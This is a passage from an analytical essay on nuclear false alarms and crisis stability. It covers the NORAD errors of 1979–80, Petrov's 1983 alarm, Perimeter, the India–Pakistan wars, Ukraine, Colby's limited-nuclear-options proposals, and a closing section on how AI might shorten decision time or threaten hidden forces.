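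NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The next failure came in 1980, when a 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles coming from submarines and, 18 seconds later, 200. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but within two minutes SAC's duty controller had sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

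The display at SAC cleared and then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first alarm, the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and later 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already hit. NORAD's staff could not see these numbers because their screens received the data by another route.

According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't fit the pattern of a real attack, and each post was seeing different data. Even so, the alert lasted about half an hour. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everybody knew there was no threat, and the conference set off further precautions. Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was happening.

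NORAD then ran the same equipment again to find the fault. On 6 June the error returned, a program meant to catch it failed, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. Afterwards NORAD changed the format of the test message, and SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with the sensors' own data before alerting the crews.

One of these alarms nearly reached the president. Robert Gates, a later director of the CIA, recounted Brzezinski's story in his memoirs. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to hit back. He did not wake his wife, since he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The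 National Security Archive places the calls in November 1979, but Kimball's date of 3 June 1980 fits better, because the November alarm came in the daytime.

### Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow that checked warnings from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. Relations with the United States were very bad. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. The satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more.

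*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) offers a likely explanation. The satellite viewed the American missile fields from a low angle, so they appeared near the edge of the Earth. Close to the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and some high clouds over Montana were probably in line, and the clouds reflected sunlight into the sensor. The Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit the next year so that it could always see the fields from a second angle.

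Petrov decided the alarm was false. He reasoned that nobody starts a war with only five missiles, and Physics Today adds that he distrusted the satellites and that the ground radars had detected nothing. The lack of radar detection was weak evidence at first, because real missiles would not have been visible to radar for several more minutes.

Petrov's argument from the small number of missiles was weaker than it looks now. A limited American attack, of the kind the United States had planned since 1974, might have looked much like the one on his screen. He was right that the alarm was false, but the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack if it was small.

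It is also uncertain how much depended on Petrov. Nazir and Imtiaz say in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that retaliation would have been almost certain had he reported an attack. But his report would have gone first to the main warning centre, and the General Staff and political leaders would still have had to act on it. Forden and colleagues think the computers may have forwarded the alarm automatically, because Petrov recalled calls, apparently from the General Staff, asking for more information. If so, his superiors already knew about the alarm, and his contribution was to tell them not to believe it. Korducki (2025) reports in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* that Podvig doubts Petrov alone prevented a strike.

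### How much an alarm proves

How far an officer should believe an alarm depends on how likely an attack seemed before it sounded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If p is the chance of an attack on a given day, the chance that an alarm is real is

0.99p / (0.99p + 0.001(1 − p)).

In quiet times, the probability of an attack on a given day, p, might be one in a million. Over a million such days there would be about 1,000 false alarms and one attack, so an alarm would be real only about 0.1% of the time. In a severe crisis, p might be one in 100. Over 10,000 such days there would be 100 attacks, 99 of them detected, and about ten false alarms. An alarm would then be real about 91% of the time with the same equipment.

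The duty officers of 1979 and 1980 were therefore right to be sceptical. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that low tension in November 1979 made some people doubt the warning from the start. In a crisis the same scepticism could be a mistake, because false alarms in quiet years teach an officer little about how to treat a warning when tension is high.

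A second sensor helps a great deal if it is independent. Suppose a radar has the same error rates as the satellites and shows nothing when it should already have detected the missiles. In the crisis case, the chance that the attack is real falls from 91% to about 9%. Checking the sensors exposed the NORAD errors this way. Agreement among several displays is much weaker evidence if they all get their data from the same computer, as they did in November 1979.

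The 91% figure may also be too high, because in a crisis both sides move forces, hold exercises and use their equipment in unusual ways, which can produce more false signals. If the false-alarm rate rises to one day in 100, only half of the alarms in a crisis would be real.

Even if leaders were 91% sure that an attack was real, launching would carry a 9% chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake. If the attack were real, launching would save some missiles but not the cities. A government with a second-strike capability can wait to see whether warheads explode and still retaliate. Its leaders need to know this before a crisis, because they will not have time to work it out during an alarm.

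### Able Archer and the Norwegian rocket

Leaders can also make the opposite error and treat ordinary events as warnings because they already expect an attack. From 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, told its officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear strike. One task was to count lighted windows in defence ministries at night. The officers' reports could increase the alarm in Moscow even when the officers themselves did not believe the signs pointed to an attack.

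In November 1983, six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO headquarters staffs practised requesting and authorising the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. American intelligence reported that the Soviet Union had put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force intelligence general in Europe, did not recommend a matching American alert. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* credits his and Petrov's gut feelings with saving the world.

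Others doubt that nuclear war was close in November 1983. An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. In 1990 a presidential advisory board reached nearly the opposite view, that the United States might unintentionally have put relations with Moscow on a hair trigger. The historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that Soviet and allied intelligence services had followed NATO's Able Archer exercise closely and knew it was an exercise.

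The evidence that the Soviet leadership expected war that week is thin. The aircraft alert does not settle the question, since a cautious air force might take that step either because it feared an attack or merely as a precaution. Perroots's restraint was still sensible, because an American alert would have been a real change in nuclear forces for Soviet officers to interpret in the middle of an exercise about using them.

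On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. It set off an alarm in Russia because it looked to radar operators like a missile from an American submarine. Even a single missile could have been meant to blind the radars with a high-altitude explosion before a larger attack. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

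President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, which linked him to his commanders, for the first time. The people who might have launched on warning were therefore discussing a research rocket, but that does not mean they were close to a launch. Within minutes the operators could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and relations with the United States were fairly good, so a surprise attack was hard to believe. Yeltsin also had some reason to advertise that he was in command, because he was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya.

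### Did the safeguards work?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980. They judged that the system as a whole had worked, in the sense that people had corrected the machines' error. They considered SAC's order to start engines prudent, because bombers had only minutes to escape and could not attack without many further steps. A later opinion piece on Warrior Maven similarly calls the claims of a near miss greatly exaggerated and points out that the alarms never led to a missile attack conference.

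The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan is less confident. As the National Security Archive summarises his argument, the false warnings were "normal accidents", the kind that complex systems keep producing, and officials preferred to blame a chip or a tape rather than the design of the command system. The same errors could have been more dangerous during a political crisis or at the same time as real Soviet missile tests. Congress's auditors at the GAO were also more worried than the senators, and reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false warnings nearly caused an international crisis.

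The defenders are right about June 1980. No sensor supported the warning, no senior commander recommended a launch, and the president was not on the line. The night call to Brzezinski is less reassuring. If it did happen that June, officers at the command posts had decided that the data were false while Brzezinski, who would brief the president, still believed them because the alarm had reached him before the doubts did.

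The record also contains fewer relevant successes than it seems. If each of the four threat assessment conferences had independently had a 50% chance of going badly, all four would still have ended well one time in 16, so four good outcomes don't rule out a risk that high. The hundreds of easier cases are better evidence of how the safeguards handle routine signals than of how they would handle a convincing warning in a crisis. The record therefore gives little reason to assume the safeguards would hold in a crisis, though it doesn't show that they would fail.

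Sagan points out that the false warnings came from test messages NORAD sent to make its warning system more reliable. The program installed to catch the error missed it. Precautions can also alarm the other side. Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers who detected an American alert might order their own and start a chain reaction. An official answered that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

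### Perimeter

The Soviet Union, like the United States, feared an attack that would destroy its leadership. In the 1980s it built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, so that an order to retaliate would still get through. The National Security Archive describes the system as semi-automatic. If it lost contact with political and military leaders and detected nuclear explosions, a few officers deep in a bunker could launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

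Accounts disagree on how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it (Horowitz 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*). In most accounts, it would first notify the General Staff of an attack and wait for an answer. If none came, authority to launch would pass to local commanders. The system followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning.

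The most important uncertainty is what orders the officers in the bunker had, which the public record does not show. If they could refuse to launch, Perimeter resembled the delegation that Brodie had suggested in 1946, with machines to help them judge whether an attack had happened. If they had to launch whenever their panel showed that the conditions were met, their presence was closer to a formality. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied command systems, was uneasy that Perimeter gave so few people so much power with so much automation. The public record also does not show how well the sensors could tell an attack from an accident that cut communications.

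Perimeter arguably made a mistaken war less likely. A Soviet leader who received a doubtful warning could activate it and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died, so he would have less reason to launch within minutes on satellite evidence. This benefit depended on his trusting the system. Keeping it secret removed most of its value as a threat to the Americans. Once the bunker crew had sent the launch order, they could do nothing to end the war.

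## Wars and crises between nuclear-armed states, 1999–2026

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and a year later they fought in the mountains of Kashmir. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary, finds only three cases of serious, deadly fighting directly between two nuclear-armed states: the Sino-Soviet border clashes of 1969, the Kargil war of 1999 and the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025. Russia has also faced three nuclear-armed states indirectly since 2022, because the United States, Britain and France have armed Ukraine. These conflicts are the best available evidence on whether a government can gain anything by force under the threat of nuclear war, and whether it can stop before nuclear war begins.

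### Why mutual deterrence may permit smaller wars

Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, explained in 1965 how nuclear weapons could make small wars more likely. If two states each have a second-strike capability, neither will start a nuclear war over a border post. Each knows this about the other, so seizing a border post looks fairly safe. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox. It holds only if the attacker believes that its enemy will not use nuclear weapons and that the fighting will not get out of hand. Snyder recognised that if the attacker doubts either, the fear of nuclear war deters small attacks too.

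In 2019, Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald developed this into a theory of nuclear crises, which *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty 2026) applies to South Asia. The theory classifies crises by how much either side would gain by using nuclear weapons first and how well leaders can control escalation. The paradox holds when there is little to gain and control is good. If there is little to gain but control is poor, a crisis becomes a contest in brinkmanship. If first use offers a large advantage, leaders with good control can escalate step by step, as Kahn imagined, while leaders with poor control face what Bell and Macdonald call a firestorm. Governments have to guess which kind of crisis they are in, and the two sides may guess differently.

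### How a conventional war can threaten nuclear forces

Barry Posen's *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) described how a conventional war could turn nuclear without anyone intending it. An air force that wants to bomb tanks and bridges first destroys the enemy's radars and airfields. Some of those radars may also protect nuclear missiles, and some of the airfields may hold nuclear bombers. The enemy sees its ability to retaliate shrinking and cannot tell, in the confusion of war, whether this is a side effect or the aim. It may then disperse its weapons, give local commanders more authority to fire them, or fire before it loses more. One of Posen's worries was American plans to hunt Soviet submarines in northern waters, where the Soviet Union kept submarines armed with nuclear missiles.

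Threatening to punish the attackers does not help much, since they have not decided to escalate. It is more useful to tell them in advance which targets would look like an attack on nuclear forces.

Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, extended the argument to satellites, radars and communications that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. In a war over Taiwan, China might attack American early-warning satellites because they help missile defences shoot down its conventional missiles. The same satellites would detect a nuclear attack on the United States, so Washington might think that China was disabling them to prepare for one. Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning". He also describes a "damage-limitation window". If American plans to destroy Chinese nuclear missiles before launch depend on equipment that China is gradually disabling, the president has a reason to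 act while the plans can still work.

Kroenig and Massa, in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, reply that these theories rest on a false "use it or lose it" logic, because a government that stands to lose some of its nuclear weapons still has a strong reason not to invite retaliation by firing them. They add that states have often used systems with both nuclear and conventional roles without starting a nuclear war. Their first point is a good answer to Posen, but neither of Acton's mechanisms depends on a government fearing the loss of its own weapons. Their historical point is also less reassuring than it sounds. American B-52s, which can carry nuclear bombs, dropped conventional ones on North Vietnam and Iraq, but neither country had nuclear weapons it could have used if it misread the attacks.

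### Kargil, 1999

In the winter of 1998–99, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between India and Pakistan, and occupied mountain posts that Indian troops had left for the winter. From there they could fire on the road that supplied Indian forces farther north. Pakistan hoped to cut that road and draw other governments into the Kashmir dispute. Its planners seem to have expected fear of nuclear war to keep India's response small.

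India found the intruders in May and sent infantry, artillery and aircraft against them. Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee forbade his forces to cross the Line of Control, although this meant soldiers had to attack uphill against prepared positions. Pakistan pretended the intruders were local militants and kept its air force out of the fighting. Its foreign secretary warned that Pakistan might use any weapon in its arsenal to defend its territory. Bruce Riedel, an adviser to President Bill Clinton, later wrote that American intelligence had seen Pakistan preparing its nuclear forces. Pakistani officials denied it, and no public evidence settles the matter.

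By 4 July, Indian troops had retaken several important peaks. That day Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif met Clinton in Washington and agreed to withdraw, and the fighting ended later in the month. India had lost more than 500 soldiers and Pakistan at least several hundred. Pakistan achieved none of its aims. Its planners had correctly expected India to limit the war, but India recovered the heights within those limits and also won unusual American support.

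Sharif later said that the army chief, General Pervez Musharraf, had not told him the full plan. Musharraf said he had. If Sharif was right, he had enough political control to end the operation, although he had never really decided to start it. Musharraf overthrew him in October 1999.

### Nuclear threats over Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 to bring it back under Moscow's influence and keep it out of NATO. President Vladimir Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen in their history, and three days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on special alert. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons, so he presumably meant these threats mainly for the governments that might help it.

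NATO governments refused to send troops into combat or enforce a no-fly zone, since either would have meant shooting at Russians. Russia did not bomb the depots in Poland through which Western weapons arrived. Western governments did lift their limits on weapons, one after another. The United States sent long-range rocket launchers in June 2022, promised tanks in January 2023, and in 2024 let Ukraine fire American missiles into Russia. Schelling's account of limits helps to explain why the limit on troops held while those on weapons did not. Everyone can see whether NATO soldiers are fighting, but a missile that flies 300 kilometres differs only in degree from one that flies 80.

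The danger of nuclear use was probably greatest in the autumn of 2022, when Ukrainian forces were advancing. The journalist Bob Woodward later reported that American intelligence had put the chance at about 50% if Ukraine trapped the Russian troops around Kherson. Russia withdrew them across the Dnipro in November, so nobody knows whether the estimate was accurate. Ukraine later hit the kinds of target that worried Posen and Acton, including an early-warning radar in May 2024 and nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which supports Kroenig and Massa's argument. But Russian officers knew that Ukraine had no nuclear weapons, so its strikes could not be preparation for a nuclear attack. They would have found that much harder to rule out if American missiles had hit the same radar.

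By the end of 2025, Russia held about a fifth of Ukraine and had suffered hundreds of thousands of casualties. The invasion had led Finland and Sweden to join NATO. Ukraine had kept its government, and the war continued into 2026. Russia's nuclear weapons probably helped keep NATO's armies out and slowed some arms deliveries, but they did not make Ukraine surrender or its suppliers abandon it. Putin could therefore continue the war more safely than a non-nuclear ruler could have, but he was not much closer to winning it.

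### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist spot in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and offered to take part in a joint investigation. India refused, and on 7 May it struck nine sites that it linked to militant groups. Two of them, Muridke and Bahawalpur, lay deep in Pakistani Punjab, where India had not attacked since 1971. The Stimson Center study treats the strikes more as a signal than as an attempt to weaken the groups, because Pakistan had two weeks' warning and had tried to evacuate likely targets. India wanted to show that it would punish terrorism anywhere in Pakistan.

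India avoided Pakistani military targets and called its action "focused, measured, and non-escalatory in nature". It may have lost aircraft because of this restraint. Pakistan claimed to have shot down six jets, and the study finds evidence for up to four. Bombing Pakistan's air defences first would have protected Indian pilots, but it would also have looked like the start of a larger war. In Clausewitz's terms, the Indian government put the war's political logic ahead of its military grammar.

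The fighting could have ended that day, after India had struck and Pakistan had inflicted losses in return. Pakistan's leaders apparently thought those losses too small. According to India, Pakistan sent waves of drones across the border over the next two nights, and Indian drones attacked Pakistani air-defence radars in response. India said its response was the same in kind and intensity. But Pakistan publicly denied sending any drones, so many Pakistanis saw the Indian response as a fresh attack. India also hit Lahore, a far larger city than those Pakistan had targeted. And each radar India destroyed made Pakistan easier to bomb later, whatever India said about its intentions.

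On 8 May the American vice president, JD Vance, called the war "fundamentally none of our business". The next day, after alarming intelligence that officials have never publicly explained, he phoned Prime Minister Narendra Modi to warn of a dramatic escalation. That night India struck air bases across Pakistan, and Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles. One of the bases, Nur Khan, is near the capital and, according to BusinessWorld, just over a mile from the body that handles Pakistan's nuclear planning. BusinessWorld also reports Clary's warning that the attack may have seemed more dangerous than India intended. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later claimed that the army had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile was nuclear. He had an interest in making India look reckless, but a cruise missile fired from across the border does leave very little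 time.

The two armies' operations chiefs agreed on a ceasefire over their hotline on 10 May, after American diplomacy. Fewer than 200 people had died, more than 50 of them near the Line of Control. Both governments claimed victory. Modi said that India would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail" and that such strikes were the new normal. Pakistan said its own strikes had denied India the freedom to strike at will. The fighting showed that India could hit targets across Pakistan and that Pakistan could inflict losses in response.

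It is less clear that India's strikes will prevent another attack like the one at Pahalgam. South Asian Voices (2025) lists India's earlier attempts to punish Pakistan: a large mobilisation in 2001, raids across the Line of Control in 2016 and an air strike on undisputed Pakistani territory in 2019. Each response has made it harder for an Indian government to do less after the next attack.

McClafferty interviewed 30 experts and former officials and diplomats from India and Pakistan. She concludes that leaders mostly escalated deliberately, because both sides believed they could fight a limited war without it becoming nuclear. Her Indian and Pakistani interviewees disagreed about how weak the incentives to use nuclear weapons first had been. Experience may also have made both sides overconfident. ORF America counts six major crises between the two countries since 1998, and neither used a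 nuclear weapon in any of the six. But that record, like the false alarms that ended harmlessly, does not show that the risk was small.

### Does the larger arsenal win?

India and Pakistan have arsenals of similar size, so their crises reveal little about whether nuclear superiority wins concessions. In 2013 the journal *International Organization* published two statistical studies of that question with opposite conclusions.

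Matthew Kroenig studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 2001. He divided them into 26 pairs of opponents and counted each pair once from each side, for 52 observations. States with more warheads than their opponent achieved their basic goals in 14 of 26 cases, compared with 4 of 26 for states with fewer. The advantage remained after he controlled for other differences, including conventional strength.

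His explanation was that a state expecting less damage from a nuclear war can run a higher risk of one. Under the cost rule, a state with an object worth 10 at stake can accept at most a 1% risk of a war that would do it 1,000 in damage. If superiority halves the damage, the limit doubles to 2%, but if it only reduces the damage to 950, the limit rises to just 1.05%. Jervis thought that between states with second-strike capabilities, superiority reduces the damage so little that it is nearly useless.

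Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined 210 threats from 1918 to 2001 in which one state demanded that another give something up or change its behaviour. Threats from nuclear-armed states worked about 20% of the time, and threats from other states about 32%. Their statistical models showed no significant advantage for nuclear states in general or for those with larger arsenals. They argued that a nuclear threat is hard to believe when the threatening state's survival is not at stake, because carrying it out would do that state enormous harm and might destroy whatever it wanted to take.

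The two studies partly measure different things. Kroenig counts a state as successful if it keeps what it already has, while Sechser and Fuhrmann look only at attempts to force a change, which Schelling also thought was harder than preventing one. Nuclear superiority might therefore help a state hold its position without helping it take anything.

Both datasets also have weaknesses. Kroenig's 52 observations are not all independent, because he counts each pair of states twice and some crises supply several pairs. The state with more warheads was often the United States, which also had a larger economy and navy that could explain its successes. Sechser and Fuhrmann can count only the threats that governments made openly. If weaker states usually give way to nuclear powers before being threatened, the remaining cases will be unusually hard, and nuclear powers' success rate will look too low.

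On balance, Sechser and Fuhrmann's conclusion seems the safer guide for governments. Russia's experience in Ukraine, which neither dataset covers, fits it fairly well. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, yet it kept fighting Russia, which has thousands.

### The end of New START and a failed conference

The United States and Russia have also lost New START, the treaty signed in 2010 that limited each of them to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for inspections and data exchanges. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes this largely to the war in Ukraine and to American doubts about whether the existing arsenal was large enough to deal with China's growing one as well. Losing the information may be as serious as losing the limits,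 because officers who know what is normal in another country's forces can better interpret something unusual.

New START never covered tactical nuclear weapons, which usually have shorter ranges and are meant for the battlefield. According to The Korea Times' *Tactical nukes are a gateway drug to Armageddon* (2026), the United States has about 200 and Russia roughly ten times as many.

In May 2026 the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. Under the treaty, which remains in force, the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament and the other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty* (2026) attributes the latest failure mainly to references to Iran's nuclear programme that the United States had insisted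 on. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five powers' unwillingness to talk seriously about disarmament.

### Colby's case for limited nuclear options

Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, thinks the United States needs a better way to fight a limited war against a nuclear power. In a May 2026 speech to officers at the National War College (*Remarks by Under Secretary of War for Policy Elbridge Colby*), he cited Clausewitz to argue that the costs and risks of a war must stay in proportion to what Americans have at stake. He ruled out total victory over a nuclear-armed great power, called escalation dominance unrealistic, and warned that an enemy fighting close to home might care more about the outcome than the United States would.

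Colby proposes stopping the enemy from seizing and holding an ally's key territory. If the invasion fails, the enemy has to choose between accepting a tolerable defeat and risking escalation. Colby calls this "favorable escalation management". If the enemy will not stop, the United States could selectively inflict further harm while offering a settlement. He also expects that if the enemy escalates, more countries will join the coalition against it.

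In August Colby applied this thinking to nuclear weapons. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Pentagon review would recommend more limited nuclear options, which probably means more types of tactical weapon. Colby argued that a president who could order only enormous strikes might refuse to order any. In an interview for Górski's *F-35s and new missiles*, the Polish analyst Artur Kacprzyk describes the problem Colby has in mind. An adversary losing a conventional war might fire a few warheads and threaten to fire more unless the war ended on its terms. The United States would want to respond with a few precise nuclear weapons of its own, possibly against Russia and China at the same time.

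The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) welcomes the part of the plan in which Colby reportedly wants to put less emphasis on damage limitation, the requirement to destroy as many enemy nuclear weapons as possible before the enemy can fire them. The association argues that this requirement has enlarged arsenals and given Russia and China a reason to launch early in a crisis. Dropping it would also remove much of the pressure behind Acton's damage-limitation window. But the association opposes adding more tactical weapons because it thinks they would make nuclear war more likely, and because the United States already has a low-yield submarine warhead and an adjustable-yield bomb, with new cruise missiles on the way.

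Colby can reply that existing weapons might not reach their targets or cover two regions at once. Admiral Richard Correll, who commands American nuclear forces, says that more options would make an adversary less willing to use nuclear weapons first. He may be right, but more options would not resolve Ball's 1981 doubts about controlling a nuclear war once it has begun. Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* reports Colby's own fear that one side could misread a military move as preparation for a total attack. A small American nuclear strike could easily be misread that way. According to Liang, a 2022 report that Colby co-wrote recommended planning limited nuclear strikes on China's defence industry as well as its troops. Chinese leaders might not recognise such strikes as limited, just as the Soviet team in Proud Prophet did not.

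Political leaders would also have a harder task under Colby's plan than they had at Kargil or in May 2025. India and Pakistan kept their wars conventional, and both times the United States helped them stop. In a war between the United States and China, no outside power would have comparable influence over both sides.

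## How AI could change crisis stability: arguments since 2018

Colby's plan for limited war assumes that leaders in Washington and Beijing would have time to recognise a small attack as small. Researchers have argued since about 2018 over whether artificial intelligence would make this harder. In 2018 RAND, an American research organisation, published a paper by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn on AI and the risk of nuclear war, based on discussions with experts. According to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), the experts feared that better sensors and faster analysis could convince a country that its nuclear forces were vulnerable. They also feared that commanders might order strikes recommended by software that had received false information.

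Armed forces have automated parts of their nuclear systems since the 1960s with programs that follow fixed rules. The newer worry is mainly about machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data and applies them to new cases. As Horowitz points out, armed forces have barely begun to use it in nuclear systems, so nobody can measure its effect on a crisis. The debate therefore relies on causal arguments, a few war games and some surveys.

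### The mutual fear of surprise attack

Schelling described the underlying problem in the late 1950s. A householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But each may think the other is about to shoot, and each knows the other may be thinking this, so either might fire in self-defence. Two governments are in a similar position if each would suffer less in a war by striking first.

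Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government would lose 1,000 if the enemy struck first, 900 if the government did, and nothing if neither attacked. If p is the probability that the enemy will attack, the government's expected loss is 1,000p if it waits, while it loses 900 for certain if it strikes first. Striking first gives the smaller expected loss only if p is above 900/1,000, or 90%, so leaders would have to be almost sure that an attack was coming.

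Now suppose that better tracking lets the government destroy most of the enemy's missiles before launch. It would then lose 400 instead of 900 by starting the war, and the threshold would fall to 40%. A leader who thinks an attack is 30% likely should still wait, since the expected loss from waiting is 300, but one misleading report could push the estimate above the threshold. The enemy can make the same calculation, so it has more reason to fear an attack, and therefore to strike first, even if its own tracking has not improved.

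Losing 400 would still be a catastrophe, and many leaders would refuse to start a war because of such a calculation. But the example helps to separate the arguments about AI. Better tracking lowers the threshold, misleading software can distort the estimate that leaders compare with it, and faster fighting leaves them less time to correct a mistake. If leaders let a computer launch the weapons, nobody makes the comparison at the time of launch.

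### Less time to decide

Robert Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, spoke of operating at "machine speed". A force whose software can identify targets and assign weapons within seconds may strike again before the enemy has responded to the first attack. The enemy then has to automate too or accept a disadvantage. A government that could lose a conventional war within hours may fear it will have no time to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It may therefore plan to launch on warning, or authorise commanders in advance to fire on their own, and either policy makes a mistake harder to stop. Horowitz adds that people in a hurry rely more on intuition and less on deliberate reasoning.

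*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a war game in which players commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems. The players chose how much autonomy to allow and used these settings to show resolve. This was much like rocking the boat in Schelling's example, because a commander who gives weapons more freedom to fire shows resolve by giving up some of the ability to hold them back. In the game, the speed of the systems led to inadvertent escalation.

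Wong and colleagues also concluded that crewed ships and aircraft may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly attempts to de-escalate. A commander who slows a ship and turns it away may be offering a way out of the crisis, but software built to find targets might register only a change of course. One game can show that this kind of escalation is possible, but not how often it would happen or whether the same players would have escalated anyway with slower weapons.

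Horowitz gives the best reply to the argument from speed. He argues that nuclear-armed states already plan for conventional defeats and hurried decisions, so a faster defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence. He makes an exception for conflicts in which nuclear and conventional forces share command systems, because a fast conventional campaign could also disable the nuclear forces. AI might also give leaders more time. If software reduced the time needed to confirm a missile launch from ten minutes to four, a president would have six more minutes to think.

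Leaders can also refuse to fight at machine speed. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, judged that fully autonomous weapons for defending Taiwan were at least five years from being ready. It expected American policymakers to limit their use against a Chinese blockade because of the risk of escalation. Such restraint is plausible in a blockade, which takes weeks to have its full effect, but harder to count on in an invasion, where a government that pauses to consult might lose its fleet or the beaches.

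### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

A country can retaliate after a surprise attack only if some of its weapons survive, and countries usually protect them by hiding them. Russia, China and North Korea move some of their missiles on trucks. The United States, Britain and France rely heavily on submarines.

AI could make mobile missile launchers and submarines easier to find. Drones and satellites would watch roads and bases, and software would combine their images with other intelligence quickly enough to follow a launcher from one hiding place to the next. At sea, fixed sensors could listen in narrow passages such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and software could pick out the faint sound of a submarine. The US Office of Naval Research has run a project, Task Force Ocean, to gather the ocean data this requires and train software to track submarines better than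 people do.

Once a government knows where an enemy's nuclear weapons are, it might be able to destroy them with conventional ones. The *Introduction* to the journal roundtable that included Horowitz's article warns of attacks with precise conventional missiles. The attacker might reason that its victim would hesitate to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons, even after losing many of them. A government that fears such an attack may put its missiles on higher alert, which would worry the other side.

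But an attacker that can find one missile still has to locate nearly all of them at the same moment, pass their positions to its own forces and hit them before they move. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers 20 kilometres during a half-hour missile flight. Horowitz is also doubtful about tracking submarines, because underwater drones are small, have little power and can't easily communicate through water. Monitoring even the British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known narrows, would take very many sensors and better batteries.

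The attack also has to be almost perfect. Suppose a country has 100 mobile missiles and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. On average five would survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If the country had only 20 missiles, the chance of destroying them all would be about 36%. These figures assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, whereas one flaw in the tracking software could save many missiles at once. Even so, countries with small arsenals probably have more to fear.

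This is a strong reply to the claim that AI will soon make a successful first strike possible, but a weaker reply to the fear that leaders might believe it. The 2018 RAND paper lists the perceived potential of AI as something that could affect deterrence, whether or not the capability exists. A government can't test its enemy's tracking, and the enemy has good reason to keep both its successes and its failures secret. An attacker can also be wrong. In the invented example, leaders who wrongly believed they would lose only 400 by striking first would strike if they thought an enemy attack was 40% likely, and would then lose 900.

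A RAND brief for the US Air Force concludes that a single technology rarely causes deterrence to fail, and that the danger is greatest when several technologies together aggravate older sources of conflict. For example, AI tracking software is of little use for a first strike without sensors, communications and fast missiles. The need for all of these makes a successful first strike unlikely in the near future, but it also makes progress in AI alone a poor measure of the danger.

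### What leaders see

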